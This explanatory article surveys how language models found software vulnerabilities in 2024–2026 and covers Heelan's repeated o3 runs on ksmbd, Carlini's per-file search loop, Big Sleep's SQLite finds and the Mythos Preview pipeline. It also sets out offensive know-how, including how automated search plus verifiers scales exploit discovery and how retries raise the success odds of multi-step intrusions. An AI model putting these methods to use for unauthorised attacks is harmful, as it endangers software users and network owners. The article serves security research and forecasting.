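# AI vulnerability discovery by breadth and persistence, and what forecasters expected

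## Finding flaws, exploiting them and carrying out an attack

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI systems, since 2024 mostly large language models, to find security flaws in software. Security researchers have used automatic tools for this work for decades. In late 2024 language models began to find real, previously unknown flaws in widely used programs, and in 2025 a system from the company XBOW topped a ranking of bug hunters. Models of that period were much weaker at writing attacks that used such flaws and at carrying an attack through a whole network, and this gap lasted until 2026. One explanation is that the early systems succeeded by examining many targets and trying many times, without the skill of the best human hackers, and that forecasters failed to predict this because they were thinking of those hackers. Testing this explanation requires distinguishing several kinds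 of work that are all called "hacking".

### What a vulnerability is

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 errors per thousand lines of code before thorough review. Most programming errors don't weaken security, and attackers can exploit only some of those that do.

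Some vulnerabilities are memory errors. The classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves memory for a message of a certain length, fails to check the message's actual length, and copies a longer one over whatever is stored next to the reserved space. A sender who controls the extra data may be able to control the program. Ian Beer (2020), a researcher on Google's Project Zero team, which looks for security flaws, found a buffer overflow in the iPhone code that handles radio messages from nearby devices. Using only this flaw, he could take over an iPhone within radio range and read its owner's photos, email and messages.

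Others are logic errors, in which the program's rules are wrong but its memory isn't corrupted. Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop, asks for an invoice and receives another customer's, because the developers forgot to compare the invoice's owner with the person asking. Nothing crashes, so a tester has to know what the rule should have been to recognise the flaw. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional security testers, who reported that when testing web applications they spent most of their effort on this sort of access check. Automatic tools covered many other flaws well but not these.

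A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers. An N-day is a disclosed vulnerability, usually with a patch available, that remains on systems whose owners have not updated them.

### Three jobs

Discovery produces a description of a flaw. Exploit development turns that description into an exploit, a working program or input that uses the flaw to do something the attacker isn't allowed to do. An attack on a live network ends with stolen data or control of the machines, and using an exploit may be only one of dozens of steps.

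Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows why the distinction between discovery and exploitation matters for judging AI. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and placed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not say how much better the model was at discovery, because earlier models were already good at finding flaws and companies were spending far more on finding them when the new model arrived.

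Exploits are much harder to write when they need more than one vulnerability. Modern browsers and phones run risky code inside a sandbox, a walled-off compartment, so an attacker may need one flaw to get code running, another to leave the compartment and a third to gain full control of the device. This sequence is called an exploit chain. Ablon and Bogart point out that one flaw that works intermittently makes the whole chain unreliable.

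Attacks on live networks require yet another kind of work. The testers whom Happe and Cito interviewed typically start with a foothold inside a company. They rely on known flaws and careless configuration as they collect passwords, move from machine to machine and try to reach the account that administers everything. "You don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment," one of them said, referring to Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) also distinguishes between researchers, who look for new vulnerabilities, and penetration testers, who spend most of their time on old ones. Skill at discovery may therefore be of little use in a network attack, and an AI system could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

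### How people did this work before AI

The oldest method of discovery is code review, in which an expert reads the program and reasons about where it could fail. It can find deeply buried flaws, and some research groups told Ablon and Bogart that they took pride in never using automatic tools. It is also expensive, and Happe and Cito's interviewees said that clients rarely pay for a full review of source code.

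Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, rather than reading its code. According to Ablon and Bogart, it works best on newer or simpler software, while products that many people have already examined tend to need deeper analysis. Because fuzzers look for crashes, they are well suited to finding memory errors but not the invoice problem above. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021), a comparison of detection techniques, also found that no single technique catches every type of vulnerability.

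Companies also hire people to attack them, and Happe and Cito describe commissions that vary in length and aim. In a vulnerability assessment, one person spends two to four days checking a large number of machines against lists of known problems. In a penetration test, one or two people spend five to ten days on a single target, often custom-written software, where they do look for new flaws. Red-teaming is the closest to a real attack. Three or four people work in secret for thirty days or more towards a set goal, such as a particular server, while the client's defenders try to catch them.

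Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. When Ablon and Bogart wrote, more than 26,000 researchers had signed up with the bounty platform Bugcrowd, but ten of them had collected 23 percent of the money. Most bounty hunters stop once they have shown that a flaw is real, because the developers need nothing more to fix it.

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are puzzles for training and competition. The player breaks into a small, deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden string to prove success. Happe and Cito's interviewees thought CTFs were an efficient way to learn about one kind of flaw at a time, though specialists in industrial systems found them shallow. The hidden string is a simple verifier, an automatic check of whether a reported flaw or exploit is real. Apple has since built similar flags into its operating systems so that a program can confirm how far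 a bounty hunter's exploit got.

### Who counts as an elite hacker

Status among vulnerability researchers depends much more on exploiting flaws than on finding them. Ablon and Bogart rank researchers by what they can build. At the top are people who write dependable exploits for well-defended targets, and the estimates the study collected put their number between 300 and 3,000. At the bottom are bug hunters, who find flaws and may sketch how someone could use them. There are at least ten times as many bug hunters, and the study reports that their skill can be taught.

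Beer spent six months working alone on an iPhone exploit and published an account of some 30,000 words. Colleagues called the result "a work of art" and compared it to a great moment in mathematics, according to CyberScoop's *An iOS exploit that enables iPhone takeover*. They admired what he had built on a flaw that Beer himself described as a "fairly trivial" overflow. Project Zero's detailed write-ups also bring prestige to other people's exploits. Beer and Groß (2021), for example, analyzed commercial spyware that infected iPhones without any action by the victim, and ranked its exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had seen.

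The Pwn2Own contest rewards similar feats. Entrants must use previously unknown flaws to attack widely used products, on stage and within a time limit. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the May 2026 contest awarded $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, including $505,000 to the team DEVCORE, which also won the title "Master of Pwn". DEVCORE member Orange Tsai linked four logic errors to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026). Other entrants won less because their exploit did not work in the time allowed or because somebody already knew of the flaw.

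Bounties follow the same order. In 2025, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for a chain of exploits that takes over a phone without any action by its owner. One part of a chain earns less, and a valid report of a low-impact flaw earns $1,000.

Security researchers sometimes describe their work as magic or instinct. Beer begins his account with another researcher's remark that exploits are the closest thing to "magic spells" in the real world, and one of Happe and Cito's interviewees spoke of an organ that tingles when an operation looks fishy. Happe and Cito are wary of such talk, warning that testers may find flaws where they habitually look and miss plenty elsewhere. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran of the field, recalls in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), written with Erin Ptacek, that in fifteen years of paid work the findings with the most impact "tended to be the boring ones".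 The Ptaceks also write that elite researchers' attention was scarce and went mostly to prestigious targets such as browsers. Jericho's *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) treats Thomas Ptacek's judgement with respect while adding to it.

### How long flaws last and how long exploits take

The RAND study is still the best source for a human baseline. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from one private group, which they call BUSBY. On average, 6.9 years passed between when BUSBY discovered a flaw and when somebody else disclosed it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed under 6 percent of the group's stock.

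That time is measured only from when a BUSBY researcher found the flaw, so the flaws themselves were older. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured from when a programmer introduced the mistake. The average across eleven open-source projects was about four years, ranging from roughly two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, according to TU Darmstadt's summary of the paper. Jenny Guanni Qu, a researcher at Pebblebed, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average and 20.7 at most. Her data cover bugs of every kind, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*, so they are weaker evidence about vulnerabilities.

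It is less clear why flaws survive so long. Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations for the low rate of rediscovery. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or they may be very hard to find, and both can be true. They add that some may last because nobody is looking. A persistent search of ordinary quality should find many flaws if they are plentiful and unexamined, but should mostly fail if they are hard to find.

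Exploits took far less time. In the 159 cases with usable dates, the median time from discovery to a fully working exploit was 22 days. BUSBY's developers finished 71 percent of the exploits within a month, and the slowest took 955 days. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that finding a suitable flaw generally takes longer than exploiting it.

This seems to conflict with the idea that exploitation is the harder job, but the 22-day figure needs careful interpretation. It counts only from when a researcher has judged a flaw worth exploiting, which leaves out many hopeless cases. It measures calendar time, and the researchers were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits. Defences have also improved since 2016. Discovery probably took people more time, while exploitation demanded rarer skill. A machine that can search cheaply but lacks the rare skill would then make progress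 on discovery first, as AI did.

### The claim in three parts

Breadth is the number of targets, files or flaw types that a searcher examines. Persistence is the number of attempts, or the amount of computation, that goes into one target. Insight is skill that makes a single attempt more likely to succeed.

According to the search claim, AI systems found flaws in 2024 and 2025 mainly through breadth and persistence. The claim would be weaker if those systems had found serious flaws in a handful of attempts, in code that experts had already combed through. It would also be weaker if, on equal budgets, a better model found on the first try what a weaker one missed after thousands. One researcher whom Ptacek consulted expects AI to produce working zero-days almost everywhere, but as variations on documented themes, and points out that much technique has never been published. An early AI find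 that depended on such unpublished technique would be evidence of insight rather than search. Totals of reported flaws are not enough to test the claim, because a rise may reflect either a better model or more money spent on searching.

The exploitation claim is that long, multi-stage exploitation stayed harder for AI than discovery until 2026. A system from 2024 or 2025 would contradict this if it had turned the flaws it found into reliable exploit chains nearly as often as it found them, or had completed network attacks from start to finish while defenders tried to stop it. Results depend heavily on test conditions. Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, give the model a description of the flaw, so success on either doesn't show whether the model could have found the flaw itself. They also differ in difficulty settings, since ExploitGym turns off the standard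 protections and ExploitBench leaves them on.

The yardstick claim is that forecasters underestimated AI because they measured it against elite hackers. Supporting it requires dated forecasts that turned out too low, and evidence that the people who made them were reasoning from elite skill. Forecasts that proved roughly right would count against it. So would evidence that forecasters had other reasons for their low numbers, such as expecting models in general to improve slowly, or that they were just as far off in fields where hackers' prestige plays no part. The claim also doesn't explain errors about the speed of progress. A forecaster who expected models to need a decade to write elite exploits, and saw them do it in two years, would have chosen a demanding yardstick but also misjudged how fast models would improve.

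## Why repeated search can stand in for insight

A searcher who rarely succeeds can still find a flaw by trying often enough, if each attempt has some chance of success and somebody can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The search claim rests on this reasoning. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an experiment that quantifies it.

### A hundred runs on the Linux kernel

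In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes manually checking ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He found a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has given up, although other data may be stored there by then. The flaw was in the login code. He could have explained it to a colleague in ten minutes, but finding it required seeing how three separate pieces of behaviour fitted together. When OpenAI released its model o3, he used the flaw to test it.

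Heelan sent o3 the same prompt 100 times. It included about 3,300 lines of code: the part that handles a login request, the functions it calls, and the code that opens and closes connections. The model had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it. Heelan told it to look for use-after-free errors, described how ksmbd works, and asked it to report no bugs rather than false ones. He hadn't tested whether these instructions helped, and compared writing them to saying a prayer.

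o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. In 66 it answered that there was no bug, and Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false. These figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. Two models from Anthropic did worse on the same code: Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw 3 times in 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines, and again ran it 100 times. It found the login flaw only once. But among the other answers he found a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. One connection could end a session and release its memory while a second connection was still using that memory. From the report, he also realized that his own repair for the login flaw was inadequate. He went back to o3's earlier answers and saw that some contained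 the same mistake and others had avoided it.

Heelan supplied some of the insight in this experiment. He picked the target, named the type of flaw, and chose how much code to include by checking what a reader would need to understand a flaw whose location he already knew. A commenter on the post pointed out that the new flaw closely resembled the one in the test. The 8 percent is therefore o3's success rate on a well-prepared question. An automatic system could divide up the code in the same way without knowing where the flaw was, as Heelan intended, but someone would have to pay for runs on all the parts that contain no flaw.

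### How many attempts a weak searcher needs

Let p be the chance that one attempt finds a particular flaw, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

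1 − (1 − p)^n

At o3's success rate of 8 percent per run, 28 runs give a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once. At 1 percent per run, reaching the same chance takes 230 runs.

| Model and amount of code | Successes in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 8 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3 | 76 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1 | 230 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3,300 lines | 0 | unknown, perhaps no number is enough |

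When each run has a small chance p of finding a vulnerability, it takes roughly 2.3/p runs to have a 90% chance of finding it at least once. A searcher with half the chance per run needs about twice as many runs, which may be a good bargain if each costs a few cents or dollars. On Heelan's figures, 76 runs of Sonnet 3.7 would have been about as likely to find the vulnerability as 28 runs of o3.

These are rough estimates. One success in 100 runs is compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 0.03 to 5 percent, so the estimate of 230 runs could be as low as 40 or as high as 9,000. Sonnet 3.5's zero is just as uncertain. If its chance was nil, no number of runs would have helped, but a model with a 3 percent chance would also fail all 100 runs about one time in twenty. Someone paying for a search likewise can't tell, while it is running, whether it is hopeless or just unlucky so far.

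In later tests, repeated runs of older or smaller models found some flaws but not others. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes how the security company Semgrep tried to reproduce two discoveries by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. Semgrep ran older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, several times each on the files that contained the flaws. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. But the hacker known as LiveOverflow found that small models could match large ones at finding zero-days if he ran them several times, though he didn't compare their false reports.

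A good hint also raises p a lot, much as insight would. The security company AISLE gave eight cheaper models the relevant code and detailed clues about what to look for. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw, a textbook buffer overflow, but only one fully identified the subtler OpenBSD flaw. A model's success with hints is therefore weak evidence that it could have found the flaw by searching alone.

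### False reports and what a verifier changes

Under the formula, a search succeeds if at least one of its answers is correct, but someone still has to find that answer among the wrong ones. In the 12,000-line test, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. At that rate, 230 runs would produce two or three correct reports and more than a hundred wrong ones, and an expert would have to read them all. Heelan admits that with so many false reports, he might not have studied each one carefully enough to notice o3's better repair.

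Wrong reports can also be plausible. In *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, Claude told a non-specialist that a small program was flawed because an attacker who controlled a certain setting on the computer could make the program run hostile code. After some research, the non-specialist realised that the same was true of practically every program on the machine. The reports Jericho got a few years earlier, when he asked ChatGPT to find a simple kind of web flaw in a body of code, were easier to dismiss. Every flaw it reported was imaginary, and some were in files that didn't exist.

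A verifier, a program that rejects wrong answers quickly and with little computation, saves most of the expert time that repeated search would otherwise require. Heelan wrote, in reply to a comment on his post, that with such a check it wouldn't matter if 99 percent of a model's output was nonsense. He found it more useful to think of language models as similar to fuzzers, "sampling from a distribution", than to argue about whether they reason.

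Memory errors suit this approach especially well. In their February 2026 work, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source software. They concentrated on memory errors because they could confirm them by watching for crashes and by running tools that detect forbidden uses of memory. A later report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), states that all 112 flaws the team had sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. Logic errors, such as the online shop's invoice flaw, have no comparable check. Early AI successes may therefore reflect which flaws are easy to confirm as much as which are easy to find.

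Confirming that a crash is real doesn't establish how serious it is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high. Anthropic's contractors agreed with the model more often, giving exactly the same rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. Human review also remains the slowest part of the process. In early 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had several hundred Linux crashes he hadn't reported because he hadn't had time to check them, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. The newsletter thereformedanalyst argues that security teams already had more findings than they could use, so faster discovery mostly adds to the backlog for the people who decide what to fix.

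### Diminishing returns

A real program contains many flaws, some easy to find and others extremely hard, which affects how much extra attempts help. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. For a standard set of 25 test programs, they calculated that 512 machines would expose in under a minute what one machine exposed in five hours and forty minutes.

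Finding new flaws took far more machines. Each additional flaw required a multiple of the machines that had found the last, perhaps twice as many, so the number needed rose exponentially. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding a sixth.

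The explanation applies the earlier formula to each flaw and adds the results. Suppose the easiest flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of turning up per attempt, the next 1 in 200, the next 1 in 400, and so on. Doubling the number of attempts then turns up roughly one more flaw, so finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many attempts. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern in simulations that assumed many rare flaws and a few common ones. The pattern disappears if all flaws are equally hard to find.

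Other work on fuzzing broadly agrees. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites an earlier study in which Zhao and Liu found diminishing returns in six projects and concluded that developers also needed human hackers. *UltraFuzz* (2020) disputes part of Böhme and Falk's account, reporting that well-coordinated machines sped up the search by a factor greater than the number of machines. Hard flaws would then take less machine time to find, though still much more than easy ones.

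A searcher can escape diminishing returns by improving the method, because a better fuzzer raises the chance of success on every attempt. Security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk made this point, and one suggested that better methods could cut costs by orders of magnitude. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which simple fuzzers stop finding flaws in a program after a few months, while more creative methods are still finding them ten years later. That result depends on the assumed rates, but it is a reasonable description of what happens when a language model, which reads the code, searches a program that only fuzzers have searched thoroughly.

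The other option is to switch to another target. Most of the flaws in a program that nobody has fuzzed can be found with relatively little effort, so one practitioner told Böhme and Falk that "fuzzing everything a little" should be lucrative.

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues tested whether human hackers find more bugs by searching many programs than by concentrating on a few. In November 2019 they divided twelve people from US Cyber Command into two teams. One team spent four days on two programs, while the other could choose from about a thousand and was encouraged to give up quickly on difficult ones. The teams then swapped approaches. Both used fuzzers, and the researchers later made three runs of everything the teams had set up. The narrow search found 2 to 4 bugs per run, and the broad search found 23 to 49.

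Nosco and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and these two were harder than average. They argue that this is why a team should search broadly, and they call the usual preference for spending months on one target "a cognitive bias in the hacker community". If they are right, skilled people were leaving easy flaws unfound well before language models could look for them.

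### Scarce attention and Carlini's loop

Thomas Ptacek made a similar argument about AI in March 2026. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he recalls that leading exploit developers used to learn peculiar details of font-rendering code, such as how font libraries are laid out in memory. They learned these details because it helped them break into browsers, which were valuable and prestigious enough to justify the effort.

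Few people with such skills would put the same effort into a printer or a router. A criminal might collect a ransom by breaking into one, but a reliable browser exploit was worth more. Ptacek concludes that the shortage of people able to attack it protected a great deal of unglamorous software, in addition to whatever defences it had. Once AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task on their own) can supply skilled attention cheaply, he expects attackers to stop choosing targets carefully and aim at everything. The neglected products are also harder to fix. Browsers update themselves, but somebody may have to drive to a hospital and press a button on a machine to update it.

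Ptacek attributes this only partly to repetition. He argues that models have absorbed the documented types of flaw and an enormous amount of source code, which gives each attempt a reasonable chance of success. He compares the rest of the work to a long jigsaw puzzle that an agent can keep working on without getting bored.

Ptacek's main example is a loop that Carlini described to him. A short script prompts Claude to look for a vulnerability in a project, starting from one file, and repeats the prompt for every file. A fresh run of the model then checks whether each reported flaw is real. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100 percent, though he doesn't say what counts as a success. The second run is also a less reliable check than a crash test, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

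Each run starts from a different file because many runs with an identical request would report the same easy flaw. Changing the starting point sends each run along a different path through the code, so one loop provides both persistence and breadth.

Carlini and his colleagues later refined the method by having the model first rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting flaws. Agents then start with the highest-rated files. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including one serious flaw. The run that found the serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and his colleagues treat that figure as meaningful only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A fair price for the flaw is some share of the cost of the whole search.

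Repeated search doesn't fully explain the results. When Carlini tried to reproduce his Linux results with models six to eight months old, they found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found. The method was much the same, so most of the difference probably came from Opus 4.6's higher chance of success per attempt.

### Tasks that may not allow a second try

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, from January 2026, Heelan considers when a group can get results simply by buying more computation. He had recently used AI agents to write more than 40 exploits for a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. He predicts that many kinds of hacking will soon depend less on how many hackers a group employs than on how many tokens it can afford. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge by the token.

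Heelan gives two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires somewhere to work, suitable tools and enough ability to make a sensible next attempt after a failure. Second, it must have a fast, accurate and automatic verifier. Exploit writing meets both. An exploit lets its user do something forbidden, so the test is to try doing it. In some of his experiments, the target program had no normal way to open a network connection, so an incoming connection proved that the exploit worked.

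If those conditions were enough, exploit writing should have progressed at least as early as discovery, because exploits are so easy to verify. If it lagged early on, the reason would have to be that the models' chance of success per attempt was too low for repetition to help at an affordable price.

Heelan's third consideration is whether the agent can search offline. An attacker can install a copy of the target software on their own machine, fail many times and use only the attempt that works. But nobody has a copy of a company's whole network to practise on. Moving between machines, keeping access and stealing data all require some searching inside the real network, where one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan is less confident that using more tokens will lead to success at these tasks. He suggests watching a similar job, the maintenance of large computer systems,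 where an agent also can't try again after a mistake such as deleting the main database. If companies begin to sell agents that do this job unaided, the same models can probably do more of an intruder's work.

Being able to retry failed steps can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. The chance of completing all of them is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the attacker can try each step twice, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1 percent of the time. The chance of completing the attack rises to 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. If defenders notice half of the failed first tries and throw the attacker out, each step succeeds 94.5 percent of the time and the whole attack succeeds only about 18 percent of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and one failure often makes another more likely, so these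 numbers are illustrations, not predictions.

An attacker who gets only one try at each network can partly make up for that by attacking many networks. With a 4 percent chance against each, the attacker has about a 90 percent chance of getting into at least one of 54 similar networks. That may be enough for a criminal who would take a ransom from anybody, but it doesn't help a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry.

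### What repeated search may not reach

The most serious objection that Ptacek's colleagues raised is that some techniques are undocumented. If experts have never written a method down, a model may be unable to use it, however many times it tries. There is little evidence on this. GPT-5.2 solved Heelan's hardest exploit-writing task in a way he had never seen, but he suspected that professionals already knew the solution. Jericho accepts the objection for flaws that sell for a million dollars or more but considers it irrelevant to most hacking, which still succeeds with old, familiar methods.

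Another colleague pointed to layered defences, which can make a flaw hard to exploit even after an agent has found it. How much protection they give depends on whether the attacker can test each layer separately. Suppose there are four layers and each attempt on a layer succeeds 8 percent of the time. An attacker who learns only whether all four attempts worked together needs about 24,000 tries on average. One who can confirm each success before starting on the next layer needs about 50. Ptacek expects agents to be able to confirm each step, and *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* makes a similar case. It describes agents that first check whether they can reach a suspected flaw, then whether they can trigger it, and only then try to get past the defences. Against such agents, protections that worked mainly by making an attacker's job tedious lose much of their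 value.

The calculation assumes that every layer has a weakness the model can find. If a layer has none, more attempts won't get past it. Layers also protect some software much better than others. Jericho points out that they don't help a public website whose flaw lets visitors send commands straight to its database.

Models can find real flaws even if, as another objection holds, they only match patterns from past ones. thereformedanalyst regards pattern recognition and the use of known flaw types as the models' main strengths, and some of Anthropic's examples fit that description. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 searched GhostScript, a program for processing PDF files. It tried fuzzing and then reading the code, with little success. It then looked through the record of past changes, found a security fix, and located another place where the developers had not made the same fix. This took persistence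 and a known pattern, and Ptacek thinks people find most vulnerabilities in much the same way.

Another of the February finds is harder to describe as copying. The developers of CGIF, a library for GIF images, had assumed that compressed data would never be larger than the original. Claude worked out how the compression method could produce larger data and built an image that made it do so. According to Carlini and colleagues, a fuzzer could have run every line of the library and still missed the flaw, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. Mistaken assumptions about size are a well-known cause of buffer overflows, but finding this one required an understanding of the algorithm, and trying more random inputs probably would not have made up for lacking it.

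## Case reports of flaws that AI systems found

In early October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Project Zero described the error a month later and believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The researchers had picked SQLite because a team in a US government contest had found a milder flaw in it earlier that year.

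### Big Sleep and the search for variants

Google's researchers gave Big Sleep a recent change to SQLite's code, together with the programmer's description of it, and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current code. They had collected recent changes and removed the trivial ones by hand. They chose this approach because they had noticed that attackers kept exploiting variants, close relatives of flaws that developers had already fixed, and that fuzzers weren't catching them. They also thought that language models would do better with a definite starting point.

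The successful run used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to the way SQLite plans a search. The agent suspected one function and adapted a test that came with the change to check it, but the test needed a component that wasn't installed. The agent looked for a built-in substitute, wrote a new test and crashed the program, though in a different function from the one it suspected. The code there was meant to receive a column number, but it mishandled the special value −1 and wrote outside its reserved memory. After the crash, the agent precisely explained the problem, which it had described only vaguely before.

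People supplied the general idea for this search, and its breadth came from trying many recent changes. The agent showed some skill in recovering from the failed test and working out how to reach the relevant code. It also had some luck, since the flaw was only loosely related to the change it started from, but the researchers point out that human searches often go the same way. They gave the agent a good verifier by using a copy of SQLite with its internal checks switched on, which stopped as soon as the bad value appeared. Google published neither the number of runs nor their cost, so outsiders cannot estimate the chance of success per run.

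People had not overlooked this flaw for long, either. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the flaw appeared in an official release.

Fuzzers had missed the flaw because Google's public fuzzing service tested SQLite without the extension that contained it, and another fuzzing set-up used an older version of the function that didn't have the mistake. The researchers then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a popular fuzzer. They checked that its sample inputs included the relevant keywords, ran it for 150 hours of processor time and found nothing. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't help much. The fuzzer seemed to need an example very close to the one that caused the crash, because measuring which lines of code an input reaches gave it little guidance.

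The failed attempt is only modest evidence that fuzzing couldn't have found the flaw. It used 150 hours of processor time, which is about six days on one processor and under half a minute for the company with 25,000 machines in Böhme and Falk's example. AFL is also poorly suited to SQLite, which rejects most random text as invalid. Google's researchers thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

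### A tip from threat intelligence

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that the flaw was critical, that only attackers knew about it, and that they might soon use it. The search began with information from Google's threat intelligence group. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

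This case is much weaker evidence of Big Sleep's ability than the first one. If Walker is right, attackers had already found the flaw, and Google had learned something about their plans, which may have narrowed the search a great deal. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details, so it was unclear what information Big Sleep had received and how Google knew that an attack was likely. The flaw was real, and SQLite's developers had fixed it in late June. But without knowing what information the agent was given, nobody can say whether it needed insight or only had to check a short list of places.

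### Five hundred flaws from Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reported that its February 2026 work with Claude Opus 4.6 found about 500 flaws that its team had validated, including the ones in GhostScript and CGIF.

A model that fails on most attempts can still produce a total like this if it makes enough attempts. In their April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues describe a test on about a thousand open-source projects. They started one run from each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) and recorded the worst crash the model could cause. Opus 4.6 produced 150 to 175 basic crashes and about 100 that were one grade more severe. It therefore failed to produce a crash from about 96 percent of the entry points but still ended with some 250 crashes. Not every crash is a vulnerability, and this test was separate from the one that produced the 500 flaws.

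The individual flaws are better evidence of how Opus 4.6 worked than the total of 500. The GhostScript find resembles the first Big Sleep case because both began from an earlier change to the code. But Opus 4.6 chose that starting point itself, whereas Google's researchers had designed this step for Big Sleep in 2024. The CGIF flaw depended more on reasoning about an algorithm. Both approaches contributed to the 500, but the total doesn't show in what proportion.

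### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the same simple set-up as in its earlier searches. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a closed-off environment without internet access, and gave the model a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability. The model would typically read the code, identify a possible flaw and run the program to check whether it was real, adding debugging tools where they helped. It then reported either that it had found no flaw or that it had found one, with an input to demonstrate it and instructions for reproducing it.

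The search assigned one agent to each file, as in the loop Carlini described to Ptacek, and took the files in order of their rating. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that interprets data straight from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Experienced testers judge files in much the same way when deciding where to begin. If a project has 5,000 files and its serious flaws are in the 500 with the highest ratings, ranking saves nine tenths of the cost. But if a dangerous file gets a low rating, the search may run out of money before reaching it and miss its flaws.

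A final agent then judged whether the flaw in each report was real and interesting. It mainly filtered out reports of flaws that were technically valid but would affect hardly anyone. Human specialists checked the most serious of the remaining reports before Anthropic sent them to developers.

People contributed very little to each search under this system. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also got results by asking the model to look for serious flaws overnight. Any insight needed to find the flaws must have come mostly from the model or from knowledge in its training data.

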